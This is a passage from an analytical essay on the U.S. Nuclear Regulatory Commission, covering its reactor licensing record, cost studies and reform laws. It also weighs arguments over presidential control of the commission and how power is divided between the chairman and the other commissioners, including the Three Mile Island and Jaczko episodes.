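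The NRC staff met their 42-month review schedule, and in their self-assessment, *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), they blamed NuScale for some of the extra work. The company had applied before it finished testing the valves of its emergency cooling system, and the tests led to many design changes. NuScale also had to address the risk that boron, which slows the nuclear reaction, would become unevenly distributed after an accident and allow the reaction to restart. The company had asked for 60 days to answer each of the staff's questions, twice what the staff had proposed, and met that deadline about 70 percent of the time.

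The staff admitted faults of their own. They began the review without giving NuScale an estimate of the resources it would take, and they did not notice early enough that they had exceeded their internal estimates. They made detailed estimates only for the final phases. Reviewers worked in separate groups and did not always know how much their topic mattered to the safety of the whole reactor, so they spent some effort on minor risks. Earlier reviews of new reactors, going back to the 1990s, had mostly run late or taken a lot of staff time.

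NuScale's next review went much better. The NRC approved a more powerful version of the reactor in May 2025, and the review took less than two years and cost less than expected, according to Power Magazine's *NuScale’s 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order*. The staff already knew the basic design, which must have helped. Trump signed his executive order the same month, so it can hardly explain the improvement. The article's headline indicates that NuScale was still waiting for its first firm order.

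### Oklo's failed application

In March 2020 a start-up called Oklo applied to build and operate a very small reactor, the Aurora, at the Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC rejected the application on January 6, 2022, and gave its reasons in a letter to the company (*Oklo Inc*, 2022).

The staff had found large gaps in Oklo's application at the start. Normally they would have told the company to fill them before the review began. Instead they accepted the application and divided the review into two steps, the first of which was meant to settle four basic questions in about five months. They closed the question of which regulations applied to the Aurora and merged another into a third, which left two open. Oklo still had to explain how it had chosen the worst accident that could credibly happen, and to justify its claim that the reactor needed no specially regulated safety equipment to control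 the reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material.

In December 2020 Oklo asked the NRC to pause its technical review. The following July the company sent two reports on its methods, which the NRC staff found too conceptual to review. The staff described what was missing and held three more public meetings. In October Oklo sent revised versions that, in the staff's view, contained no substantive new information. By the time the NRC rejected the application, the technical review had been paused at Oklo's request for about half its length.

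This account comes from the NRC, which was a party to the dispute. Still, the case is weak evidence that the agency blocks safe reactors. *NRC Denies Oklo Combined License Application* (2022), a notice from GAIN, a federal programme that helps nuclear developers, points out that the NRC never concluded that the Aurora was unsafe. The agency also left Oklo free to apply again. The critics have a stronger case when they say that the NRC built its procedures around large water-cooled reactors. A company with a very different design may have to get approval for a new way of proving safety before anyone examines the reactor.

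### The claim about two reactors

Trump's order compares reactor approvals before and after 1978. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized the construction of 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of the reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978, only two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, have entered commercial operation.

The claim is accurate for construction approvals, but the NRC licensed dozens of reactors to operate after 1978. Under the older two-licence procedure, a reactor with a construction permit from 1974 might not receive its operating licence until 1984, and the order's comparison counts it in the earlier period. The busiest years for reactor openings were 1973 to 1987, when 87 American reactors began operating, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy and Climate Change Mitigation*. The NRC licensed Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee to operate as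 late as 2015, more than 40 years after construction began.

The order also claims that the NRC "has failed to license new reactors", which is wrong. The agency approved 14 reactors under combined licences in the 2010s. Their owners abandoned two in South Carolina partway through construction and never started building ten of the others. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the long gap in construction before 2013 largely to cheaper gas plants and the memory of earlier delays.

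The collapse in orders also began before the NRC existed. In 1974 demand for electricity fell unexpectedly and inflation made it hard for utilities to raise money, according to a report from the time quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Utilities postponed nuclear plants in particular because they cost so much to build. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) listed slow and uncoordinated regulation as one of five main causes of the cancellations and delays that followed. The others were weaker growth in demand, trouble with financing, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and construction problems such as a shortage of skilled workers.

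Some utilities gave up while the NRC was still considering their applications, and the agency's slowness may have discouraged them. Others already had permission to build. The NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* includes the Bailly plant in Indiana, whose owner cancelled it in 1981 even though it had a construction permit.

These causes are hard to separate because a delay costs more when interest rates are high. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described a reactor in Washington State whose owner had stopped work after spending $2.1 billion and completing 60 percent of it. If the owner had borrowed all that money at 10 percent, each further year of construction would have added $210 million in interest. A year's delay would have added much more to a plant's cost in the early 1980s, when interest rates were high, than in the 1960s, whether it was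 caused by a regulator or by a contractor who poured the concrete badly.

The NRC may have been too cautious even when it approved a plant, because a company may decline to use a licence if the conditions attached to it make the plant too expensive. To test this, researchers have to look at what made construction costs rise.

### What the cost studies attribute to regulation

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2020) tracks how the cost of each component of American plants changed. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than the reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick structure around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part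 of that increase. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

The researchers' method shows where the money went more clearly than why it was spent. A project may need more supervisors because it is badly managed, or because the NRC wants proof that workers made every weld correctly. In the second case, regulation causes the cost even if no rule mentions supervisors. Regulation's true share of the cost could therefore be larger than the part researchers can trace to particular safety requirements.

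*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. (Nordhaus is the same campaigner who testified to Congress.) Costs rose steeply in the United States, more slowly in several other countries, and fell in South Korea. This is evidence that nuclear plants do not inevitably become more expensive, but it does not show that regulators made the difference, since South Korea also built similar reactors one after another, which let its workers learn from repetition.

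In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected that the original paper compared "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if a company could build it in a single night and pay no interest. They argued that this hid much of the real expense, and that including early experimental and demonstration reactors was misleading. The first objection is a good one, but it can also count against regulators. If they caused some of the delays, leaving out interest hides part of the cost they added.

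The two studies indicate that regulation caused some of the rise in costs, but not all of it. Neither study can establish how much cheaper American reactors would have been if the NRC had been less strict.

### How safe is safe enough

The critics' case also depends on how much safety the NRC should aim for. In a 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the commission said that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of the people around it. It also said that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity.

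The commission then put numbers on these goals. For people living near a plant, the risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. About 2 in every 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the second goal allows an added risk of about 2 in a million per year. In a population of 100,000, that is one extra death every five years, among roughly 1,000 cancer deaths that would have happened anyway.

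These are goals, not licence conditions. Applicants still have to satisfy the NRC's detailed rules, including the duty to reduce radiation doses further where reasonable. Nordhaus objected that the agency accepts the comparison with other energy sources in principle but ignores it in its decisions. If reviewers compared a new reactor with a coal plant, they would usually find the reactor much safer.

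Nordhaus also suggested a different standard, under which the NRC would tolerate any risk too small for epidemiologists to observe in the people living near a plant. This would allow much more harm than it seems to. Among 100,000 people, about 2,000 die of cancer in a decade, and chance alone can easily change that number by 90. A plant that killed 50 people in that time could escape notice, while the NRC's goal allows 2 deaths. The standard would also be loosest where few people live, because effects are harder to detect in small populations. Nordhaus's comparison of nuclear power with coal is a stronger argument, since regulators tolerate a measurable number of deaths from coal.

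### What Congress did in 2019 and 2024

Members of Congress from both parties came to accept much of the case for faster licensing. In the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, they told the NRC to set standard review schedules and write a new licensing framework for advanced reactors. The framework was supposed to focus on the most important risks and let companies choose how to meet safety targets.

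The staff's draft disappointed the people who had asked for it. The Breakthrough Institute complained that it was twice as long as either rulebook it was meant to improve on, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Breakthrough Institute tells NRC to “go back to the drawing board”*. Congress had changed the assignment, but the agency writing the rules still had the same habits. The GAO's *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023) credited the NRC with reorganizing its offices and creating dedicated review teams, but found that it still had more to do.

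The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly rate that the NRC charges companies developing advanced reactors. For certain work, the rate is now $154 instead of $337, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. Past design certifications took NRC staff about 179,000 hours on average. If the lower rate applied to every hour, a review of that length would cost about $28 million instead of $60 million.

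The same Act required the NRC to work efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, saw this as a step back towards the Atomic Energy Commission's double role. In *Congress wants to turn the nuclear regulator into the US industry’s cheerleader—again* (2024), he complained that Congress had approved the Act overwhelmingly without public hearings, and thought that interested parties had written it.

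The law's wording is milder than he feared, because an agency can avoid unnecessary limits on an industry without promoting it. But the distinction is easy to lose. *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a White House fact sheet on the 2025 order, describes the law as a directive "to rapidly promote nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety".

Both Acts passed with large bipartisan majorities, and neither changed the commissioners' fixed terms, the limit on members from one party, or the protection against removal. Congress thought it could make the NRC faster by changing its instructions, deadlines and fees, without giving the president more power to fire the commissioners.

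## Whether the commission should answer to elected officials

Congress left the commissioners' protections in place in 2019 and 2024, so voters who objected to the commission's decisions could elect a new president but could not quickly replace the commissioners. Some people think this put the agency beyond democratic control, while others think it was the main reason to trust the agency's decisions. They disagree about whether the protections are wise, which is separate from whether the Constitution allows them.

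### The case for presidential control

Engineers can estimate how likely a reactor is to melt down and what another safety system would cost, but those estimates don't determine how much more people should pay for electricity to prevent one death. In 1986 the commissioners set their safety goal at 0.1 percent of everyday risk, though 0.5 percent or 0.01 percent would also have been consistent with the facts about reactors. The commissioners were unelected, yet their choice could affect electricity prices and how much coal the country burned. Supporters of presidential control regard such choices as political and want voters to be able to reverse them.

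In the June 2026 ruling on removal protections, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must be removable by the president, and that "then, and only then, can they remain accountable" (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, 2026). Republicans welcomed the ruling on the same grounds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the president controls the agency, a voter who thinks it licenses reactors too slowly or too carelessly knows whom to blame. Under the older arrangement, a president could blame commissioners whom a predecessor had appointed, and the commissioners could blame the law.

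The commissioners' slowness is the best practical evidence for making them answer to elected officials. After the 2019 reform law, they took an average of 270 days to vote on the policies and rules their staff sent them, according to Breakthrough Journal. Their own procedures called for 18 to 60 days, and they met the deadline only 20 percent of the time. They left a cybersecurity rule proposed in 2017 undecided until they withdrew it in 2025. But presidents could already remove commissioners for neglect of duty, so the delays are a better argument for using that power than for letting presidents fire commissioners at will.

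The NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, said in June 2026 that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). He said the agency agreed with the Trump administration about speeding up licensing and was not compromising on safety.

Presidential control would not always favour the industry. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) reports that, at a private meeting of former commissioners and senior staff, one participant warned that a president who opposed nuclear power could use the same control against it. Someone who wants voters to decide should accept that possibility. It is a greater problem for a company planning a reactor, because several presidents will hold office during the years it takes to build and the decades it takes to pay for itself.

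### The case for distance

A president who pushes a regulator to be lenient can announce new reactors and lower costs within a few years, while any resulting accident will probably happen under a later president. If 100 reactors each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage per year, roughly the estimate for Davis-Besse before the cracking problem, the chance of at least one such accident during a four-year presidency is about 2 percent. If weaker regulation doubled the risk, that chance would rise to only about 4 percent, but the chance over 40 years would rise from about 18 percent to 33 percent.

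Another participant at the meeting that Bowen and Ponangi summarized said that recent decisions at the NRC might cause no immediate danger, but that the people who made them would have left government by the time a problem appeared, and nobody could hold them to account.

Three former NRC chairs warned that combining less independence with promotion of nuclear energy was "a recipe for corner-cutting at best and catastrophe at worst" (Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, 2025). They also thought that less independence would hurt American companies abroad, where regulators are more willing to license a design the NRC has approved. In a letter to Congress supported by 27 former senior NRC officials, Burns and Ostendorff argued that a single serious accident could ruin the planned expansion of nuclear power, as Three Mile Island had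 set the industry back for years (*The Importance of Maintaining Nuclear Safety*, 2025).

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has less reason than former commissioners to defend the NRC's powers. He has often accused the agency of favouring the industry at the public's expense, but he still called preserving it in its existing form "the best hope" of preventing an American Fukushima. These positions are consistent, because a regulator that already gives in to companies may do so more easily if a president is also pressing it to.

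Defenders of the NRC's independence also cite Congress's intent in 1974. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025), Representative Frank Pallone said Congress had insulated the agency "from the whims of any President" because nothing else would keep the public safe. This overstates how much lawmakers discussed presidents, since they were mainly worried about officials who both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), law professor Jud Mathews describes the Act as leaving promotion to the president and giving licensing to an independent commission. Presidential control can revive the problem those lawmakers worried about, because a president who controls both the Department of Energy and the NRC has the final say on promotion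 and safety, much as the AEC commissioners did.

A fixed term does not make commissioners think further ahead, however. They serve for five years, so they, like elected officials, will probably have left before an accident reveals their mistakes. A fixed term removes only one reason to be lenient, the fear of being fired by a president who wants a project to succeed. The NRC was lenient without a president's intervention when it postponed the shutdown at Davis-Besse.

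### Three complaints about accountability

People who call the NRC unaccountable may mean that the president cannot direct it, that the public cannot make it act, or that courts seldom overrule it. These complaints call for different remedies, some of which conflict.

To direct the agency, a president would need the power to fire commissioners or approve their rules. Neither power would help a family who live near a reactor and believe its owner is breaking the rules, and both could hurt them if the president wants the reactor to keep running. The family need someone outside the agency's staff to consider their complaint. If judges defer too much to the NRC, Congress could let more people sue or tell judges to examine the agency's decisions more closely. That would also give a reactor's opponents more ways to delay it, which most advocates of faster licensing would strongly oppose.

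### Congress and the Inspector General

Committees in both houses of Congress question the commissioners at public hearings. In May 2026, senators asked whether staff cuts and pressure for speed would lead the NRC to skip steps. Commissioner Bradley Crowell answered that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. A hearing can publicize such a warning but cannot require the agency to hire anyone.

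Congress can compel the NRC by passing a law. Breakthrough Journal notes that Congress once forced the agency to revoke a policy on radiation risks it considered too small to regulate. Congress wanted more caution in that case, but in 2019 and 2024 it wanted faster licensing. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) observes that the NRC has changed its approach to companies many times since 1975, amid demands from its staff, Congress, outside critics and occasionally the industry. A new law normally needs majorities in both houses and the president's signature, so it is a clumsy way to correct a single bad decision. Budget pressure is quicker and can depend on far fewer people, as Senator Domenici showed in 1998.

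The president appoints the NRC's Inspector General, subject to Senate confirmation. One part of the office audits the agency's procedures and another investigates alleged wrongdoing by its staff, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspector General*. The office reports to Congress twice a year. It can uncover documents that outsiders would never see, but it cannot shut a reactor or reverse a licensing decision, and the commissioners can reject its findings, as they did over Davis-Besse. Its influence depends on whether Congress, the press or the commissioners take up what it finds.

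### Petitions for enforcement

Under an NRC rule, 10 CFR 2.206, anyone may petition the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a company's licence. A board of NRC managers and staff recommends whether to accept the petition for review. If the agency accepts it, the director of the relevant office decides it. The commissioners may take up the director's decision within 25 days, but the petitioner may not ask them to.

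The NRC received 38 such petitions in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 and issued no orders in response, according to the Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017). This does not prove that the agency ignored good complaints, because the auditors did not judge whether any petition deserved an order, and a petition may lead a company to fix something without one. The auditors found that the staff followed the agency's guidance and documented their decisions.

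Staff told the auditors that the guidance's criteria for rejecting petitions were subjective. For example, they could reject a petition because a "proceeding" was already under way, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In 2003 the NRC had promised to assess the petition process periodically, but 14 years later the auditors found no record that it had ever done so. NRC managers agreed with the auditors' recommendations to clarify the criteria and start the periodic assessments.

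Some petitioners had the more basic objection that the staff who made an NRC decision also reviewed petitions challenging it. Both staff and petitioners told the auditors that the process was not meant for appeals. Yet someone who believes the NRC has wrongly let a plant keep running may have no other way to challenge that decision. Courts offer little help because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action.

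An outside reviewer who could make the NRC reconsider would address this complaint more directly than presidential control would. The reviewer would have to dismiss weak petitions quickly, since some NRC staff reported spending more than 150 hours on one petition.

### Why courts seldom overrule the agency

Judges gave nuclear regulators wide latitude even before the NRC existed. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a federal appeals court called the regulatory scheme "virtually unique" in how much responsibility and how few instructions Congress had given the agency.

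The Supreme Court's decision in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) arose partly from a dispute over waste from a new nuclear plant in Vermont. The AEC had written a general rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, including its disposal, for use in every licensing case. The agency let objectors comment and speak at a hearing but not cross-examine its experts. An appeals court found this inadequate, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that judges could not demand more elaborate procedures than the law required just because the subject was important. The justices added that Congress had chosen to try nuclear power and that courts had only a limited role in reviewing that choice.

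The Court considered a later version of the same rule in *Baltimore Gas* (1983). The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release no radiation into the environment, while acknowledging that this was uncertain. The Court again sided with the agency unanimously. It said that judges reviewing this kind of scientific prediction should generally be "at their most deferential". In effect, this left the prediction to the NRC as long as the agency had considered the uncertainty and explained its reasoning.

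Neither ruling established that the NRC was right about waste. Anyone who sues the agency has to show that it broke the law or reasoned badly, whether they are a company that finds a safety requirement excessive or a neighbour who finds it too weak.

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation. Mathews thinks this could protect the NRC from extreme presidential demands, because no president can redefine "adequate protection" at will. But he warns that courts act only after the agency has decided, and that they examine some parts of a licensing decision less closely than others. The Court also limited who may bring such cases when it ruled against Texas in 2025. A president who wanted leniency could get it without reinterpreting the statute if officials accepted a more optimistic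 estimate of how a valve will perform, which a judge is much less likely to question.

### What each side has to explain

The NRC changed course when Congress told it to, which suggests it was more accountable than its critics say. Critics can rightly reply that Congress took years to pass its reforms and that the agency was slow to carry them out, but firmer deadlines and clearer instructions might have solved the problem without giving the president control.

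Given this history, those who want the commission insulated from elected officials have to explain why pressure from a president would be more dangerous than the pressure Congress already applied. Breakthrough Journal sees no difference in principle. Macfarlane (2025) wrote in *Trump just assaulted the independence of the nuclear regulator* that presidents and Congress used to stay "at arm's length" from regulators' decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the 1998 budget threat.

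Congress usually has to act in public and through general laws, while a president can privately press a commissioner about one reactor. Participants at the former officials' meeting discussed what would happen if the White House demanded changes to a safety rule and a majority of commissioners refused. One thought the commission must make the final decision but did not know whether it would, and expected the public never to learn how the dispute ended. Commissioners have traditionally explained their votes in writing, but another participant feared that these records might now stay secret for 20 or 25 years. Such secrecy would undermine the democratic case for presidential control, because voters cannot punish a president for a decision they do not know about.

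A president hears complaints about expensive electricity, which the NRC has little reason to consider. Supporters of presidential control must still explain why a president would give enough weight to the risk of an accident when, if one happens, it will probably be after the next election. The most persuasive reason is that a president who wants many new reactors needs the public to trust nuclear power. But that trust can survive years of weak regulation if nothing goes wrong, and voters choose presidents on so many issues that reactor safety will rarely decide an election.

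Part of the disagreement would disappear if elected officials decided how much risk was acceptable for all plants, and protected commissioners decided whether a particular reactor met that standard. Voters would control the value judgement, and a company would gain less by lobbying the president about its own plant. The standard would have to be much more exact than "reasonable assurance". Otherwise the officials handling each case would still be choosing how much risk to accept, as they did at Davis-Besse.

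## How power is divided between the chairman and the other commissioners

Each of the five commissioners has one vote, but the chairman alone directs the staff, prepares the budget and takes command in an emergency. The president can make another commissioner chairman at any time, so a president's influence over the NRC depends partly on how much the chairman can do without a vote. Most of this division of power dates from 1980, after a presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident recommended abolishing the five-member commission.

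### The accident at Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Two days later, a plant employee told Charles Gallina, an NRC official at the site, that the employee's wife had just heard the agency was recommending an evacuation. Gallina checked the radiation readings, heard from an NRC inspector that conditions were improving, and phoned the agency's offices to try to have the advice withdrawn, according to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account on a local campaign group's website. That day the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, said that he and the state's governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions", as quoted in a later Washington Post editorial.

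President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a part of its report, described a serious lack of communication among the NRC commissioners, the headquarters staff, the field offices and the people at the plant. The Kemeny Commission doubted that five commissioners deciding together could manage an emergency, or even the agency itself, and said they did not seem to know their own role.

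Many of the problems the inquiry found had little to do with how many people led the NRC. A single administrator could have inherited the same problems, although one person might have found them harder to ignore. The NRC's leaders worked in Washington while most of the staff worked in the Maryland suburbs. Strict rules prevented commissioners from discussing licensing cases with some of their own senior staff. The damaged reactor had run for 13 months with several safety questions unresolved, while two NRC offices shared responsibility for it.

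In January 1980, the GAO reported on the commissioners' first five years and was as harsh as Kemeny had been. It found that the commissioners had set no measurable goals and had generally let the staff decide when the agency needed a new policy and how to write it. But unlike Kemeny, the GAO concluded in *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980* that a stronger chairman would improve the agency's daily operations and that a commission was still better for deciding policy.

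### The choice between an administrator and a stronger chairman

The Kemeny Commission wanted Congress to replace the five commissioners with one administrator from outside the NRC. The president would appoint the administrator, with the Senate's consent, for a long term that did not coincide with the president's own. The long term was meant to create an expectation of continuity, but a president could remove the administrator at any time.

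The inquiry's members also proposed other checks. A committee of up to 15 people, including at least one state governor and members of the public, would examine the agency's performance and report at least once a year to the president and Congress. The existing panel of outside reactor experts would gain the right to join licensing cases as a party and to start the process of writing a new safety rule. Although the president would have firm control over the administrator, disputes over individual licences would go to an appeal board, and nobody could appeal its decisions to the administrator.

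Carter kept the commission and gave the chairman more power. He also created the oversight committee by executive order. When his budget office proposed establishing it by statute, Commissioners Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford objected that this would undermine the NRC's authority. The committee would report partly to the Secretary of Energy, whose waste facilities needed NRC licences.

The commissioners opposed most of Carter's plan for the chairman. John Ahearne, who had succeeded Hendrie, presented their case to Congress, though he disagreed with it because he preferred a single administrator. In *Statement of John F. Ahearne, Chairman, U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, he relayed the majority's warning that the plan would cause "friction and distrust" and draw the commission into long arguments about who was entitled to do what.

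Their main argument was that a chairman who kept losing votes could use his control of the staff to frustrate the commissioners who outvoted him. A chairman with three votes has little need for extra powers, since he can usually get what he wants by holding a vote. They added that a chairman in the minority might be acting for the president, who could appoint or demote him, and that the public would have no way of knowing. In their view, the plan combined the worst features of both models because the president would gain influence without taking open responsibility for using it.

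This underrates what a chairman in the majority gains. Consulting colleagues takes time even when they agree with him, and an agency with thousands of employees cannot put every appointment and work schedule to a vote. But there was little dispute about the chairman's power in an emergency. The commissioners accepted that one person had to be able to act quickly.

Carter amended the plan in May, partly in response to hearings in Congress. The commissioners had complained that under the original version they would choose only two of the senior staff. The final version requires their approval for many more senior posts. Carter (1980) also required the chairman to delegate staff appointments and daily administration to the agency's executive director, who still reports to the chairman. On May 30 the House rejected a resolution to block the plan.

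### Who decides what

The final text of the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* leaves a short list of functions to the commissioners as a group and transfers all others to the chairman.

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Policy, rules, orders and licensing disputes | The commissioners, by majority vote |
| Whether a doubtful matter belongs in that group | The commissioners, by majority vote |
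| Executive director, general counsel and heads of the main technical offices | The chairman proposes and the commissioners approve |
| Most other staff | The executive director, under the chairman's supervision |
| Public affairs and relations with Congress | The chairman |
| Budget request | The chairman presents it and the commissioners may revise it |
| Spending | The chairman, within the division among major programmes that the commissioners approve |
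| An emergency at a licensed facility | The chairman, within the commissioners' policy guidelines |

The chairman may declare an emergency, issue orders and even set policy for that particular incident. The chairman must keep the other commissioners informed as far as conditions allow and give them a full report afterwards. The plan sets no time limit on these powers and does not require a vote on whether the emergency is real or has ended. The U.S. Code now also requires the chairman to notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day of starting to use the powers, explain why, and report to the committees at least weekly.

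The plan covers emergencies involving facilities or materials that the NRC licenses or regulates, so it is unclear whether the chairman can use emergency powers for an accident abroad. The NRC had not licensed the reactors at Fukushima, so in March 2011 a chairman who wanted to use those powers would have needed to connect the accident with something the agency regulated at home. *A Crisis of Leadership* (2011), by investigators for the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee, examines how the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, handled the NRC's response. It concentrates on how he treated his colleagues and disclaims any judgement on whether his decisions were prudent.

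In ordinary business, the chairman's authority is harder to separate from the commissioners', because a decision about resources can also be a decision about policy. The chairman is managing staff when he moves ten engineers from one review to another, but moving all of them would stop the first review and might decide what the agency does about that subject. The commissioners can vote to treat the matter as policy, but only if they know about it and can assemble a majority.

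Two other provisions are supposed to keep the other commissioners informed. The chairman must ensure that they are "fully and currently informed" about matters within their functions, and any employee may go directly to a commissioner about a critical safety problem that the agency is neglecting. In 1980 the commissioners wanted a stronger provision that would let a majority of them take up any agency business, including personnel matters. They said they would rarely use this right, but President Carter did not grant it.

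### Yucca Mountain

Jaczko's dispute with his colleagues began over Yucca Mountain in Nevada. A 1982 law, as later amended, makes it the only candidate site for permanently storing the country's most radioactive waste and requires the NRC to decide within three years whether the Department of Energy may build there. The NRC received the department's application in 2008, and its staff began writing a safety evaluation of the design.

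The Obama administration then abandoned the project. In March 2010 the department asked to withdraw its application, but the NRC's licensing board refused. The commissioners agreed to review that refusal and began voting in August. Jaczko voted, withdrew his vote a few days later and voted again at the end of October. Commission procedures called for votes within ten business days, yet the commissioners still had not ruled by June 2011. That month the NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, testified at a hearing whose record is the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The NRC Inspector General Report on the NRC Chairman's Unilateral Decision* (2012). He said that nobody consistently enforced the voting procedures. By custom, he said, the commissioners waited until all of them agreed on the wording of the order, which meant that a single commissioner could hold up a decision.

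While that case was stuck, Jaczko stopped the safety evaluation by another route. On September 30, 2010, Congress had not passed a new budget, so it told agencies to continue the previous year's projects at the same level of spending. Four days later, at the direction of Jaczko's office, senior NRC officials told the staff to instead follow the agency's proposed budget for the new year, which provided for the "orderly closure" of the Yucca Mountain work. Jaczko then ordered the staff to stop writing the evaluation.

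Bell's office interviewed 39 people and found that Jaczko had acted within his authority over spending. The NRC's general counsel had supported him. But Jaczko had told three of the other four commissioners differing amounts about his plans and had not personally spoken to the fourth, Kristine Svinicki, before the instruction went out. William Magwood said Jaczko had assured him he did not intend to end the programme abruptly. William Ostendorff knew about the closure in advance and told Jaczko it was wrong. Jaczko nevertheless told the executive director that all the commissioners had been informed and supported the instruction. Most of the commissioners later said they disagreed with stopping the evaluation.

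In *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko*, Jaczko said the investigation confirmed that his actions had been lawful, which was a fair reading of its main finding. But under questioning, Bell agreed that the fate of the Yucca Mountain review was a policy matter and that policy decisions belong to the whole commission. Asked whether failing to inform the other commissioners was illegal, Bell answered only, "It's wrong," the News Tribune reported. His deputy said one could conclude that it went against the intent of the law.

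These answers are hard to reconcile, and the 1980 plan allows the confusion. It gave the chairman control over how the staff spent their time and the commissioners control over policy. Stopping the evaluation involved both, and the plan does not specify which power prevails until a majority votes. On October 6, one commissioner proposed that the staff resume the work, but two colleagues declined to vote, so the proposal never obtained a majority and Jaczko's order stood.

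Henry Waxman, the senior Democrat on the committee, argued that events had vindicated Jaczko, since Congress later provided $10 million to close down the review. That funding supports Jaczko's budget forecast, but it does not explain why he should have acted alone on the forecast in October, before Congress had made that choice. The issue also involved much more than staffing. The government had already spent nearly $15 billion developing a repository, and according to GAO, its liability to power companies for failing to take their waste would grow by about $500 million for each year of delay after 2020.

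### Four commissioners against the chairman

By the end of 2011, all four of Jaczko's colleagues had complained about him to the White House. Magwood and George Apostolakis were Democrats like Jaczko, so the dispute was not purely partisan. In their letter, which the House Oversight Committee quoted, the four commissioners accused him of having "intimidated and bullied career staff" and warned that the situation would harm the agency's ability to protect the public.

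The commissioners of 1980 had predicted that a chairman would have the most control while the NRC staff were still drafting a policy, and that his colleagues would probably never learn how far he had changed the drafts. The committee's majority staff gave examples that closely match these fears. They reported that Jaczko wanted to see the NRC staff's policy papers before his colleagues did, and that after Fukushima he made the NRC staff withdraw one paper because it mentioned an option he opposed. Senior NRC staff felt they could no longer give the other commissioners independent advice.

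The investigators also accused Jaczko's chief of staff of pressing Magwood over a proposal to continue the Yucca Mountain work by suggesting that a vote in favour might leak and look like disloyalty to the administration. If that is true, the chairman's office was using the prospect of the president's displeasure to influence a commissioner whose protected term should have let him ignore it.

Republican staff wrote the report, and Republicans had their own reasons to attack a chairman who had helped end the Yucca Mountain project. Still, it draws on interviews with 15 NRC employees, and Bell's separate inquiry also found that Jaczko controlled the information his colleagues received. Jaczko acknowledged losing his temper, according to Fox News. The report's investigators did not claim that he had already made any plant less safe. They credited the NRC staff's professionalism with preventing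 that, but thought this could not last.

His colleagues tried to restrain him by holding formal votes on matters that commissioners had once settled informally. This took longer, as the commissioners of 1980 had also predicted. They could overrule him on a particular policy, but only the president could remove him from the chair. The four commissioners therefore had to ask the White House for help, even though Congress had deliberately kept them at a distance from it. Allison Macfarlane was chairing the commission by the time it voted on filtered vents in March 2013.

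A right to take up any business by majority vote might have shortened the later disputes. It probably would not have saved the Yucca Mountain evaluation, because the commissioners who objected in October 2010 could not assemble a majority. A more useful rule would have required the chairman to tell all his colleagues in writing before stopping a major review, and to let the work continue until they had voted. Stopping the review, rather than continuing it, would then have required three votes.

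### The president's lawful channel

The 1980 reorganization made the president's choice of chairman more important, because a sympathetic chairman could now do much without the support of a majority of commissioners. In 2025, President Trump replaced Christopher Hanson as chairman and later fired him from the commission.

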